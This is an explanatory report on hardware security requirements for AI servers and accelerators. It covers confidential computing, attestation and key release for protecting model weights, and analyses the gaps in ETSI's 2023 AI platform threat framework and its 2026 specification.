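# Hardware Security Requirements for AI Workloads and How They Are Derived from Threats

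## What the hardware must protect, and how a threat becomes a requirement

Hardware security requirements for AI workloads are the properties that servers, accelerators and their firmware must have to run AI models and handle data securely. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, in most data centres a graphics processor (GPU). Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. The required properties include isolation between users, protection of the model, a start-up process that runs only approved code, and a way to prove all this to someone far from the machine.

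Stored files and network traffic are routinely encrypted, but a processor needs readable data to compute with, and on an ordinary machine whoever controls the computer can read that data too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) list who can read a language model's weights, prompts and answers on an unprotected server: the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines), the host operating system, another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) start from the same problem in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The usual remedy is confidential computing, which runs the work inside a hardware-shielded area whose state an outsider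 can check.

### The parts of an AI server

NVIDIA's DGX H100 server is a typical example. According to NVIDIA's parts list, it has two Intel CPUs with 56 cores each, two terabytes of ordinary memory, and eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The CPUs are the host. They run the operating system and the hypervisor, and they send work to the GPUs, which are the accelerators. Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in the same package, which holds the model's weights while the model is running.

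PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside most computers, joins the CPUs to the accelerators. NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster proprietary connection, joins the accelerators to one another through four switch chips. Network cards connect the server to neighbouring servers and to shared storage. Ten solid-state drives hold the operating system and a local cache of data, which may well include a copy of the model.

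The motherboard also carries a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own memory and network port. Technicians use it to repair and restart servers remotely. Logging in gives a technician, or a thief with the same login, the functions listed in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025): a virtual screen and keyboard, firmware updates for the main processor and the GPUs, and control of the power switch.

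A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). No H100 holds that much, so the operator has to split the weights over at least two chips. Usually each chip computes part of every layer, so the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces.

Newer GPUs ease this memory limit. NVIDIA's *Core Components* lists 1,128 GB for the H200 version of the server, or 141 GB per GPU, which would hold the weights but leave almost no working memory. NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB for the DGX B200, or 180 GB per GPU, so a single GPU would be enough. But models have grown as well. Asad and Grunseid's tests include a model with 397 billion parameters at one byte each, whose weights alone need three B200s. The example here still uses the H100.

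### Assets and objectives

Hardware for AI workloads must protect four things from theft and tampering. The model's weights are the most important, because anyone who copies them has the model. The others are the training data, which may include medical records or trade secrets; the prompts and outputs, which belong to users; and the training scripts, which contain the code and settings used to produce the model and would help a rival produce another.

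The hardware must protect against interference as well as theft. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) lists each point in a model's life where somebody could interfere: the data sets, the model during training, deployment and use, the user's question, and the answer on its way back. Bursell directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology.

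Security engineers sort such harms under three headings. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read an asset. Integrity means nobody without permission can change it unnoticed. Availability means the asset, and the machine it runs on, are there when legitimate users need them. For the 140 GB model, copying the file violates confidentiality, altering a few weights violates integrity, and switching off the server violates availability.

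Confidential computing offers confidentiality and integrity but mostly does not offer availability. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an IBM Research and Ohio State University study of NVIDIA's protected GPUs, explains that an adversary who controls the host can deny service at will. Such an adversary can, for example, turn off the power, which no chip design can prevent.

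### From threat to requirement

Standards bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) list threats in tables. Going from an entry in one of these tables to hardware takes eight steps.

1. **Asset.** The thing of value: here, 140 GB of weights.
2. **Adversary.** Who might harm it, and with what access. Here it is an administrator of the host, with full control of the operating system, the hypervisor and the BMC, but without a chip laboratory.
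3. **Threat.** One stated way in which this adversary harms this asset: the administrator reads the weights in use.
4. **Security objective.** The threat turned round, with no engineering in it yet: nobody who runs the host can read the weights in use.
5. **Requirement.** A property of a particular component on which the objective depends, worded so that a tester can answer yes or no.
6. **Mechanism.** The circuit, firmware or protocol that supplies the property. Often there are several candidates.
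7. **Evidence.** The grounds for believing that this machine has the mechanism and that the mechanism works.
8. **Remaining risk.** What the administrator can still do, and what a stronger adversary could do.

People tend to skip from the third step to the sixth ("administrators can read memory, so encrypt the memory"). This can add a requirement that is unnecessary against the stated adversary and miss four or five necessary ones.

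### Roots of trust, boot and attestation

Most of the mechanisms draw on a few ideas, and all of them start from the same problem. A program that checks the machine needs checking too, and so does whatever checks that program. The checking stops at a **root of trust**, a small component that everyone assumes behaves correctly. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF's) reference architecture for attestation, that a root of trust is recognisable because the machine produces no evidence about it, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. In NVIDIA's current GPUs, the chain of trust starts from a private signing key that the factory fuses into the chip and that, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, never reaches software, firmware or the host.

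From the root, the machine starts in stages, each of which loads the next. Under **secure boot**, each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next and stops if the check fails. Under **measured boot**, each stage records a hash of the next (a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit does) so that others can later judge what the machine loaded. If an administrator installs altered firmware, the signature check catches it, but an old version with a known vulnerability may pass because it is properly signed, and then only the record reveals it. Birkholz and colleagues add that a stage must not be able to alter the record about itself, because a corrupt bootloader could then replace its own hash with a clean one.

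A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is an area of a processor whose code and data the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. On servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. In both, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.

**Sealed storage** makes data readable only when the machine is in a particular state. The chip derives the encryption key from its own secret and the measurements of the software it has loaded, so loading different software produces a different key and the data stay unreadable. The chip does this locally, without involving any other party.

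**Remote attestation** brings in a second party. The machine sends a signed report of its hardware and software, and a distant party decides what to do about it. Birkholz and colleagues separate three roles:

- The *attester* is the machine in question. It produces evidence, meaning signed claims about its own state.
- The *verifier* appraises the evidence. It compares the measurements with reference values (the known-good hashes, normally from the manufacturer), consults the manufacturer's endorsements, applies a policy, and issues a result.
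- The *relying party* has something at stake and acts on the result.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives the result and passes it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, and the verifier returns the result.

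In one of the IETF document's examples, a manufacturer ships devices containing a secret AI model in encrypted form, and its server releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. This is called **key release**, which means handing over a decryption key only after an attestation report has passed a stated policy. The attacker in this example may be the customer who bought the device.

### The administrator and the 140 GB

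Gu and colleagues write that, under the threat model for protected GPUs, an adversary who controls the host can run their own boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. The adversary can also watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, load new firmware onto the GPU, and move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. Together with the BMC's powers, these capabilities lead to the following requirements for the single threat "a host administrator reads the weights in use".

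| Place | What the administrator could do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Copy the model file | The file stays encrypted, and its key reaches only attested hardware |
| Host memory | Dump it from the hypervisor | The CPU encrypts the tenant's memory with a key that the host software never has |
| Link from CPU to accelerator | Record or alter the traffic | Both ends encrypt and authenticate everything that crosses |
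| Accelerator memory | Read it through the address window that the chip opens to the host | The chip closes that window while a tenant's data are inside |
| Links between accelerators | Intercept data at the switches, or read one chip's memory from another | The chips block direct reads by their peers and encrypt what they exchange |
| Accelerator firmware | Install a version with a back door | The chip runs only signed firmware and reports which version it runs |
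| BMC and debug ports | Read data out, or reset the chip and look at what is left | These paths carry health data only, and a reset wipes memory and keys |

One sentence about one administrator has produced seven requirements, and a system that meets six of them still leaks the model.

The sources disagree only on the accelerator-memory row. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, unlike a CPU's TEE, do not encrypt memory. The hardware controls who may read HBM, but the weights are stored there unencrypted because the chip needs them at full speed on every pass through the model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but reports that the Blackwell B100 adds memory encryption. That second claim looks weak, because no cloud provider then offered the B100 in its confidential configuration, so nobody could test it there. Asad and Grunseid, who did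 test the closely related B200, also write loosely of weights that stay encrypted in GPU memory, but the encrypted paths they list are the copies between host and GPU, the command channel and the traffic between GPUs. It is safer to assume that the memory holds plaintext protected by access control.

The lock is enough against an administrator. Reading HBM without going through the chip would mean opening the package and probing the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues exclude from the threat model because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An adversary with a laboratory and spare chips would make encrypted accelerator memory a requirement, so whether to impose it depends on who is expected to want the weights.

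During inference, the links between accelerators carry mostly intermediate results, so an eavesdropper learns more about prompts and answers than about weights. During training, they also carry updates to the weights. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA's mode for several protected GPUs, called Protected PCIe, leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed, according to NVIDIA's announcement. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the mode works only when all eight GPUs and all four switches are assigned to one virtual machine. A customer whose 140 GB model needs two H100s must therefore take eight, and the links still don't meet the requirement to protect their traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and supports up to eight GPUs.

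Key release then ties the rest together, since it is what stops the weights from ever reaching a machine that fails the other tests. Bartock and colleagues built a working prototype, in which the attester is a workload in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. It runs as follows:

1. The workload creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and puts the public one into its request for an attestation report.
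2. The verifier, an Intel service, checks the report and returns a signed token that contains the public key.
3. The workload presents the token to a key broker, which is the relying party.
4. The broker compares the token with its release policy. If everything matches, it asks a separate key store, which applies a policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the private key can open it, and sends it back. The workload decrypts the model.

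The public key inside the token prevents an administrator from using an uncompromised machine to pass attestation and then collecting the model's key on another machine.

For the 140 GB model, attestation has to cover more than the CPU. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine a composite device when each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester gathers it for the verifier. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's, and in Protected PCIe mode attestation also covers the switches.

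The evidence that these protections work is limited. Attestation shows that a machine loaded the expected firmware, but not that the firmware is free of errors. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at start-up, so it would not detect later changes. There are also few independent tests. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the system was secure. Gu and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities, but much of the system is closed, so they had to infer how it works from outside. On the H100, they found that commands to the GPU are encrypted but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data is not, which lets the host follow what the GPU is doing and perhaps reorder or repeat commands. They did not extract any weights this way. Their test machine supported only one protected GPU at a time, so they did not test a model split across two H100s.

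Three risks remain for this threat. The administrator can still shut the machine down. A flaw in the CPU's TEE would also expose the GPU, because the confidential virtual machine has full rights to configure it, and Gu and colleagues cite many published flaws in Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Everyone involved also has to trust the manufacturer, which made the root of trust and signs the firmware.

### Where AI differs from ordinary workloads

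Banks and hospitals had most of these worries before large models existed. The first difference is that a model is a single, expensive file, and every group of chips that serves it needs a complete copy. A breach of one hospital machine may expose only some of the hospital's records. If an operator runs the 140 GB model on a hundred servers, a thief can steal all of it from any one of them, so the model is only as secure as the least protected server. The owner also cannot change the weights after a theft to make the stolen copy useless, as one can with a password.

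Extending a TEE across that many chips is still at an early stage. In February 2025, Bursell said that the standards were in progress. Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, listed attestation and key management, links between chips, and device memory as problems on which hardware vendors needed outside help. NVIDIA has since claimed rack-scale protection for its Vera Rubin generation, but the claim comes from a product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, and should be given limited weight.

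Speed is another obstacle to encrypting an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Blackwell GPU reads its memory at about 8 terabytes a second and a Rubin GPU at about 22, according to VentureBeat. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted path from host to GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second. Generating one token for one user requires reading all 140 GB of weights, which takes under 20 milliseconds at 8 terabytes a second and 14 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. On that host path, software on a single CPU core does the encrypting. Dedicated circuits would be far faster, and CPUs already use them to encrypt their own, slower memory. Encrypting HBM is therefore possible in principle, but its cost explains why designers encrypt the links and restrict access to the memory instead.

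How much performance is lost to the protection today depends on who configures it. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 1 to 3 per cent for well-tuned inference on Blackwell, 30 to 40 per cent for some stock software, and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, though its own table shows throughput losses between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent. Both parties have a commercial interest in these figures. Even so, many operators would accept a loss of a few per cent, but most would switch the protection off rather than lose 40 per cent.

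The last difference is that accelerators are shared. They are expensive and their owners want them kept busy, so cloud providers rent the same chips to one tenant after another, and Nertney and Mandakolathur concede that nobody can vet every customer. NVIDIA's confidential modes assign whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so tenants do not share a chip at the same time. But the next tenant still gets a GPU that recently held someone else's weights, and those weights are protected only if the reset between tenants wipes the memory.

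## The European threat catalogue of 2023: 37 threats and the requirements drawn from them

A single threat to a 140 GB model, an administrator who reads its weights in use, led to seven requirements. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) applies the same kind of reasoning to a whole AI server, listing 37 threats and a set of properties the server should have against them. It builds on ETSI's *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022). Both are group reports, which give the views of participating members and only make recommendations. ETSI (2026) announced a standard with mandatory provisions in June of that year.

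### The 2022 survey of hardware

When ETSI (2022) released the survey, it said the survey outlined the general requirements on hardware for secure AI. The clause with that title has four short paragraphs and sets no requirements. Its most useful point is that hashing a data set and signing the hash, the standard protection against tampering, fails if an attacker has already compromised the hardware that does the hashing and signing. The compromised hardware can also leak selected data.

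The survey is more useful on trusted execution environments (TEEs). ETSI lists eight functions that a TEE should provide:

1. Isolation: the processor divides up its memory and restricts access to each part.
2. Code confidentiality: nobody outside the TEE can read the program, whether it is running or waiting to load.
3. Data confidentiality: only software inside the same TEE can read the data there.
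4. Code integrity: nobody can change the program while it runs, and attestation reveals any change made beforehand.
5. Data integrity: only software inside the same TEE can change the data.
6. Remote attestation of the software, before it starts.
7. Proof that the processor is genuine and really has a TEE.
8. Sealed storage outside the TEE, which only the TEE can decrypt.

These functions protect a program from its surroundings, but ETSI warns that running software in a TEE does not fix the software's own vulnerabilities. Each processor vendor also has its own design, and most are incompatible. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that stores keys and boot measurements, follows a common standard, so it should work the same way regardless of manufacturer.

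All of this concerned CPUs. ETSI knew of no TEE for specialised AI chips, such as tensor processing units (TPUs), and called the matter a grey area. Its bibliography does include Graviton, a 2018 research design for TEEs on GPUs.

Researchers at the time were designing systems that did not have to trust the accelerator. Slalom, a Stanford system from 2019, keeps control inside the CPU's TEE and sends the heavy matrix multiplications to an unprotected GPU. The TEE checks the results with Freivalds's algorithm. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product of two matrices, A and B. The TEE picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes on the order of n² steps, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication. A wrong C passes one check with a probability of at most one half, so a few dozen checks make an unnoticed error very unlikely.

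With this method, the GPU needs no security properties for its answers to be trustworthy. But it still has to hold the weights to multiply by them, so whoever controls the GPU can copy the model. The other system ETSI describes, Berkeley's Myelin (2018), avoids this by running a small compiled library entirely inside the TEE, so it lacks the speed of an accelerator. Neither is a good way to serve a 140 GB model whose owner wants to keep it secret. ETSI expected chip designers to be able to add a TEE to new accelerators fairly easily, since these didn't have to stay compatible with older designs. NVIDIA's protected GPUs have since met much of this need.

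ETSI follows NIST on roots of trust. The root should be as small as possible, because users have to trust every part of it without verifying it. Measured boot can then extend that trust as far as the operating system and the hypervisor.

The survey also covers hardware weaknesses. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogues of security flaws, had sorted 95 of them into twelve categories, including manufacturing and life cycle, privilege separation, memory and storage, peripherals and on-chip connections, power and clock control, and debugging. ETSI added that MITRE had not yet ranked the most dangerous hardware weaknesses as it had for software, but this was out of date on publication. CISA's *2021 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, had announced MITRE's first such list five months earlier. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Updates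 List of Most Common Hardware Weaknesses* reports that the revised list has 11 entries, only five of which were on the 2021 list.

Hardware flaws are also harder to repair. ETSI notes that a fix for a chip is often only partial, and that the owner may have trouble reaching the device to apply it. This complicates one of the 2023 requirements.

### Sixteen threats to the platform

ETSI defines an AI computing platform as the hardware, operating system and drivers on which models run, with machine-learning frameworks as an optional layer on top. It is typically a server with GPUs, in a data centre or at the edge of a network. One table lists threats to this platform, and another lists threats to its assets, meaning the models and data on it. Both tables number their threats from 1, so a P below marks a platform threat and an A marks an asset threat.

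| No. | Threat to the platform | Effect on models and data |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Physical destruction by fire, water or force | Direct |
| P2 | Unauthorised use of physical ports, such as USB or JTAG (a connector for debugging chips) | Indirect |
| P3 | Unauthorised use of remote interfaces | Indirect |
| P4 | Use of known vulnerabilities in hardware or software | Indirect |
| P5 | Gaining extra rights from a legitimate account | Indirect |
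| P6 | Attacking other users from a legitimate virtual machine, container or device | Indirect |
| P7 | Changing the system clock | Indirect |
| P8 | Altering firmware or software | Indirect |
| P9 | Installing malicious software | Indirect |
| P10 | Stealing a storage drive | Direct |
| P11 | Altering or deleting stored data | Direct |
| P12 | Flooding an interface with traffic (denial of service) | Direct |
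| P13 | Injection and buffer-overflow attacks through an exposed interface | Indirect |
| P14 | Eavesdropping on traffic to and from the platform | Direct |
| P15 | Impersonating a party to that traffic | Direct |
| P16 | Complete control, gained physically or by deceiving staff | Direct |

An indirect threat gives the attacker a position from which to attack the model. For example, someone who plugs into a debug port has not yet stolen any weights but may now be able to. The label "indirect" is odd for P6, because ETSI lists one customer stealing another's data among its consequences.

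Very little of this list is specific to AI. No entry mentions a GPU, and most entries would also apply to a bank's database server. AI servers are open to ordinary attacks too, so this isn't a fault in itself, but the table gives little help with the parts of an AI server that are new.

A bigger problem is that no entry specifies the attacker's skills, money or time. The group headings separate outsiders from insiders, but each entry begins only with a "threat agent", who could be a visitor with a USB stick or a government with a chip laboratory. Readers therefore can't use the table to decide, for example, whether accelerator memory needs encryption.

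ETSI also does not rank the threats or rate their likelihood or severity, although it lists its own method for threat, vulnerability and risk analysis in the bibliography. An operator who can afford only some of the protections therefore cannot tell from the tables which to buy first.

### Twenty-one threats to the assets

Eight of the asset threats concern the model, six the training data, five the training script, and one each the test data and inference data. Seven affect confidentiality, eight integrity and six availability. They include theft, tampering, deletion and physical destruction. Less obviously, an attacker may recover a model or data set that the owner deleted carelessly (A5 and A12), or introduce a forged model or training set (A6 and A11). A forged training set can create a back door that makes the trained model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses.

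Fifteen of the 21 threats concern files in storage. Only three concern memory: reading the loaded model (A2), changing it in memory (A4), and changing the training script in memory (A18). Counting threats is a crude measure of attention, but memory seems to get too little, since data in use are harder to protect than stored files.

ETSI also leaves out obvious combinations. It lists theft of the model from memory but not theft of the training data, which has to be in memory during training. It lists eavesdropping on inference data but not altering them, although a changed prompt or answer could do as much damage as a changed model. Some rows look like copies of others. In the entry on deleting a training set (A13), for example, the attacker deletes "the model file". A reader can guess what the entry should say, but a standard that borrows the wording would need to correct it.

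### From platform threats to requirements

ETSI groups the platform requirements under seven headings and, for six of them, states which threats the measures significantly reduce. This mapping is the useful part of the framework because anyone can use it to check the reasoning from threat to requirement.

| Group | What the platform should do | Threats it answers, according to ETSI |
|---|---|---|
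| Access control | Disable debug ports after manufacture or restrict their use; forbid remote root login; give each role the fewest rights it needs | P2, P3, P10 |
| Integrity protection | Use secure boot; support a chip such as a TPM for measurement and remote attestation | P7, P8 |
| Hardening | Close unused interfaces; remove unused modules; fix known high-risk vulnerabilities; separate the management network; run no process as root | P4, P5, P6, P13 |
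| Data protection | Encrypt and authenticate traffic; back up settings and valuable data | P11, P14, P15 |
| Audit | Log security events and changes to AI assets; protect the logs; allow their transfer elsewhere | P2, P3, P5 to P8, P10, P12, P13 |
| Response | Monitor and control network traffic; detect intrusions | P3, P7 to P9, P12, P13 |
| Resilience | Watch the health of accelerators; keep a safe mode from which the platform can recover | None stated |

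Some of the requirements follow logically from the threats. The threat of altered firmware (P8) leads to a requirement for secure boot, which a tester can check by installing unsigned firmware and seeing whether the machine runs it. The threat of eavesdropping on traffic (P14) leads to a requirement for encrypted connections, and ETSI gives HTTPS as an example.

The link for stolen drives (P10) is much weaker. If somebody removes a drive holding a copy of the 140 GB model from the server, access control on debug ports, a ban on remote root login and careful user roles won't stop the thief from reading it, because the drive is no longer in the machine that enforces those rules. A log entry may show when the drive disappeared. Only encrypting the drive or the file protects the weights, but the platform's baseline capabilities don't include encryption at rest. It appears later, as an optional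 service to customers.

Secure boot is also a poor defence against changes to the system clock (P7). A wrong time can scramble the order of the logs and help an intruder hide. Secure boot and attestation can establish that the machine loaded the right software, but an administrator can still change the time afterwards. Countering P7 requires an authenticated time source, or at least a rule about who may set the clock, but ETSI doesn't specifically ask for either.

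For known vulnerabilities (P4), the platform should fix every high-risk flaw listed in public databases. This is reasonable for software but difficult for chips, because hardware fixes are often partial, as ETSI had described a year earlier. For flaws the operator can't fix, the framework has no provision such as retiring the machine or keeping sensitive models off it. It also doesn't define "high-risk".

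ETSI lists no preventive measure against installing malicious software (P9), only detection and response. The measures listed under response watch for attacks on the network, but malicious software may arrive in a downloaded package and cause no unusual traffic until it runs. Requiring the platform to run only approved programs would prevent much of this. Secure boot already supplies the signature checks for such a rule, but ETSI does not connect the two. ETSI also lists only audit and response against denial of service (P12), but the lack of a preventive measure matters less there because filtering abnormal traffic is the normal defence against a flood.

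ETSI sets no requirements for physical destruction (P1) or complete takeover (P16). It puts both out of scope on the ground that the framework is about security technology. This is fair for P1, because fire doors and guards are not properties of a server, and a backup kept elsewhere limits the loss.

ETSI's exclusion of P16 is harder to defend. Training may stop some employees from giving their passwords to a stranger, and that is not a hardware matter. But once the stranger has full control of the host, whether they can read the model still depends on the hardware. Confidential computing is designed for this situation, and P16 is the platform threat from which most of the requirements for a TEE would follow.

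The resilience group, by contrast, has requirements but no stated threats. The platform should monitor the temperature and power of its accelerators, and slow them down or move their work elsewhere when something looks wrong. It should also have a safe mode that can restore a known state after an attack. Both requirements are sensible, and the safe mode would help against altered firmware (P8) or corrupted storage (P11). But without a stated threat, a designer can't tell which attacks the safe mode has to survive. For example, a safe mode that shares firmware with the main system may not work after an attacker alters that firmware.

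### How the services answer the asset threats

ETSI describes five security functions and services, but it stops tracing by number here and does not say which entries in the asset table each one addresses. A function runs automatically, while a service runs only when the customer's software calls it.

**Encryption** is a service with separate keys for each customer, who can allow somebody else to decrypt a model for a limited time or under other conditions. The service may also tie decryption to a particular accelerator, so that a thief who copies the encrypted file to other GPUs cannot use it. This feature is optional, since its requirement uses "may" where the rest of the list uses "should". Tying decryption to an accelerator is also weaker than releasing the key after attestation, because it checks which accelerator requests the key but not which firmware that accelerator is running.

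**Accelerator isolation** divides one GPU among several tenants. Each tenant has exclusive use of its computing units and memory and may not exceed a fixed quota. The quota limits the damage a hostile tenant can do.

**Log protection** lets customers store records of training and use in a way that reveals later changes, for example with cryptographic hashes. The platform should also restrict what administrators can do to these records. This is one of the few places where ETSI treats the platform's own staff as a possible source of harm.

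**Training recovery** restores an interrupted training run. It is measured against a recovery point objective, which is the most work the operator is prepared to lose, and a recovery time objective, which is how long the restart may take. If the platform saves the state of a training run every 30 minutes, a crash wastes at most 30 minutes of training plus the time to restart. ETSI sets no figure for either objective, so a platform that loses a week of work could still count as having the function.

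**Inference attack detection** uses a second model to classify each query as malicious or benign. The application can wait for the result before it answers, which is slower, or answer immediately and use the result to block later queries.

Matching these measures to the asset table by their wording, and adding the platform's baseline where it helps, gives the following result.

| Asset threats | Main answer | What remains |
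|---|---|---|
| Theft of files from storage (A1, A9, A17) | Encryption | Customers who do not use the service |
| Recovery after careless deletion (A5, A12) | Encryption, if the owner also destroys the key | No requirement to wipe the storage |
| Reading or changing assets in memory (A2, A4, A18) | Accelerator isolation, against other tenants | Whoever controls the host; assets in the host's own memory |
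| Altered or forged models, data and scripts (A3, A6, A10, A11, A15, A19) | Logs of changes | No required check before use |
| Deletion or destruction (A7, A8, A13, A14, A20, A21) | Backups | No requirement to keep a copy elsewhere |
| Eavesdropping on inference data (A16) | Encrypted traffic | Traffic inside the machine |

The third row covers an administrator who reads the weights of the 140 GB model while it is in use. ETSI lists this threat as A2, but the encryption service doesn't prevent it because it covers only storage and transfer. Accelerator isolation keeps out other tenants, but the administrator configures it. The framework includes TEEs for both host and accelerator, but mostly for handling keys and other sensitive operations, and the decrypted model goes back to the application. Of the seven requirements derived from this threat, the framework clearly covers only signed firmware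 and, if the customer asks for it, the encryption of stored files.

Integrity is the largest group in the asset table, with eight threats, but none of the five services is designed to protect it. Encryption may help, but only if the operator picks a method that also detects changes. With some older methods, an attacker who cannot read a file can still damage it unnoticed. The missing requirement is to check a signature on the model before loading it. ETSI includes a component that could do this, but this part of the framework does not require its use on models or data.

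Two of the services, however, address attacks that appear in neither table. Training recovery is partly a response to fault injection, in which an attacker makes a chip miscalculate. Inference attack detection deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong, and with model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. No TEE would prevent extraction, because the attacker uses the same interface as every other customer and doesn't need to break into the server. Extraction should be in the table, since a designer who works from the table could meet every confidentiality requirement and still have the model stolen.

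### Known attacks missing from the tables

Both tables omit four kinds of hardware attack. The 2022 survey discusses three of them, and one of MITRE's weakness categories suggests the fourth.

A chip's timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the work it is doing, so an attacker who measures these side channels can infer things about the model without reading any memory. The papers that ETSI lists include one on stealing neural networks through timing and another on reconstructing their architecture from electromagnetic signals. The closest threat entry is A2, but there the attacker "accesses the memory", and the resulting requirements are about access. Side-channel defenses include masking the power use of computations and limiting who can see a chip's power readings. ETSI wants the hardware monitor to offer its readings to applications and doesn't restrict which applications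 can see them. These readings may be too coarse to reveal much, but ETSI doesn't discuss whether they are.

**Induced faults.** Accelerators save energy by adjusting their voltage and clock speed. ETSI warns that attackers can exploit this to inject faults by pushing the settings outside the range in which the circuits are reliable. The damage can be the same as in A4, where someone changes the model in memory, but the attacker doesn't need permission to write to that memory. Access control therefore doesn't help, and the requirements would be fixed limits on voltage and frequency, and memory that detects and corrects errors. Training recovery would restore a crashed run but would miss a fault that changed a few weights without stopping the run.

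Most chip companies rely on outside design tools and factories, any of which could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. ETSI describes a Trojan as having a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which then leaks data or disables the chip. Normal testing rarely sets off the trigger. Testers can look for a Trojan by comparing a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean, but small changes in the manufacturing process over time make the comparison less reliable. The nearest platform threat is P8, altered firmware and software. Its main remedy, secure boot, fails against a Trojan in the processor because it relies on that processor to check the signatures.

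**Snooping between host and accelerator.** Eavesdropping (P14) and impersonation (P15) apply to traffic "to and from" the platform, so they do not cover the PCIe connection between CPU and GPU or the links between GPUs, which are inside the platform. Every weight of the 140 GB model crosses the PCIe connection when the server loads the model, so an attacker who records that traffic gets the whole model unless both ends encrypt it. A requirement to encrypt this traffic cannot be derived from P14 or P15 as written.

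The last omission follows from where ETSI draws the trust boundary, which separates the components a design relies on from those it assumes may be hostile. In the platform table, the boundary mostly runs around the server. The CPU, the accelerator and the wires between them are inside it, and attackers come from outside or from a tenant's account. Protected GPUs need a much tighter boundary that excludes the host's operating system, its hypervisor and the PCIe connection. ETSI's wider boundary also explains why so few asset threats concern memory and why complete takeover is out of scope, since there is little reason to protect one part of a server from another if the whole server is trusted.

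The 2023 framework leaves out side channels, induced faults and hardware Trojans. ETSI emphasises that the tables are "not exhaustive" and that new threats can emerge, but these three were not new, and ETSI had cited papers on all of them the year before. The framework was meant to build on the 2022 survey and avoid overlap with it, so ETSI may have considered these subjects already covered. However, the survey describes the attacks without setting requirements, so a designer who reads both documents still doesn't learn what to do about them.

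How much these gaps matter depends on the attacker. The 2023 list is a reasonable start for an operator worried about stolen passwords and unpatched software. It is much less useful to someone who rents out shared GPUs, or whose model might interest a well-equipped thief, because researchers have since published working attacks on both shared accelerators and protected memory. ETSI adopted the threat tables unchanged for the 2026 standard, but added a recommendation to protect the connection between CPU and accelerator, even though neither table lists a corresponding threat.

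## The 2026 European specification: which requirements became mandatory

Every measure in ETSI's 2023 framework was a recommendation. Its successor, ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, May 2026), also has mandatory provisions. It appears not to have been revised as of early October 2026. The threat tables are the same as in 2023, so the changes are in what a platform must do about the threats.

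In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement that a product must meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. The main provisions on hardware, and on the services that depend on it, fall into these two categories as follows.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up and models | Use secure boot | Check a model's integrity before inference |
| Access | Disable external physical interfaces, such as JTAG, after manufacture; forbid remote root access; admit only authenticated and authorised parties | |
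| Assets in storage and transit | Keep models and data sets confidential; keep tenants out of each other's content | Tie decryption to a designated accelerator; let tenants manage their own keys |
| Assets in use | Process them in secure, isolated environments | Protect the connection between CPU and accelerator; withstand denial of service |
| Shared accelerators | Reserve each tenant's share for that tenant; enforce quotas | Isolate in hardware rather than software |
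| Failure and recovery | Back up settings; detect faults in training and resume the run | Monitor the health of accelerators; keep a safe mode |

ETSI now requires the platform to keep stored models confidential, which in practice means encrypting them. This requirement closes the 2023 framework's gap in protection against stolen drives.

The requirements for integrity are weaker. ETSI has added an integrity check on the model before inference, which the 2023 framework lacked, but only as a recommendation. A conforming server must therefore reject altered firmware but may still load an altered model.

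Some mandatory provisions are hard to apply as written. Taken literally, the ban on "external physical interfaces" covers the network port. The next provision requires access control on the physical interface, which would be pointless if every interface were disabled. In 2023 these two measures were alternatives, so a maintenance engineer could keep a debug port if it had access control. ETSI probably wants manufacturers to disable the debug ports and control access to the rest, but a tester needs to know which ports belong to which group.

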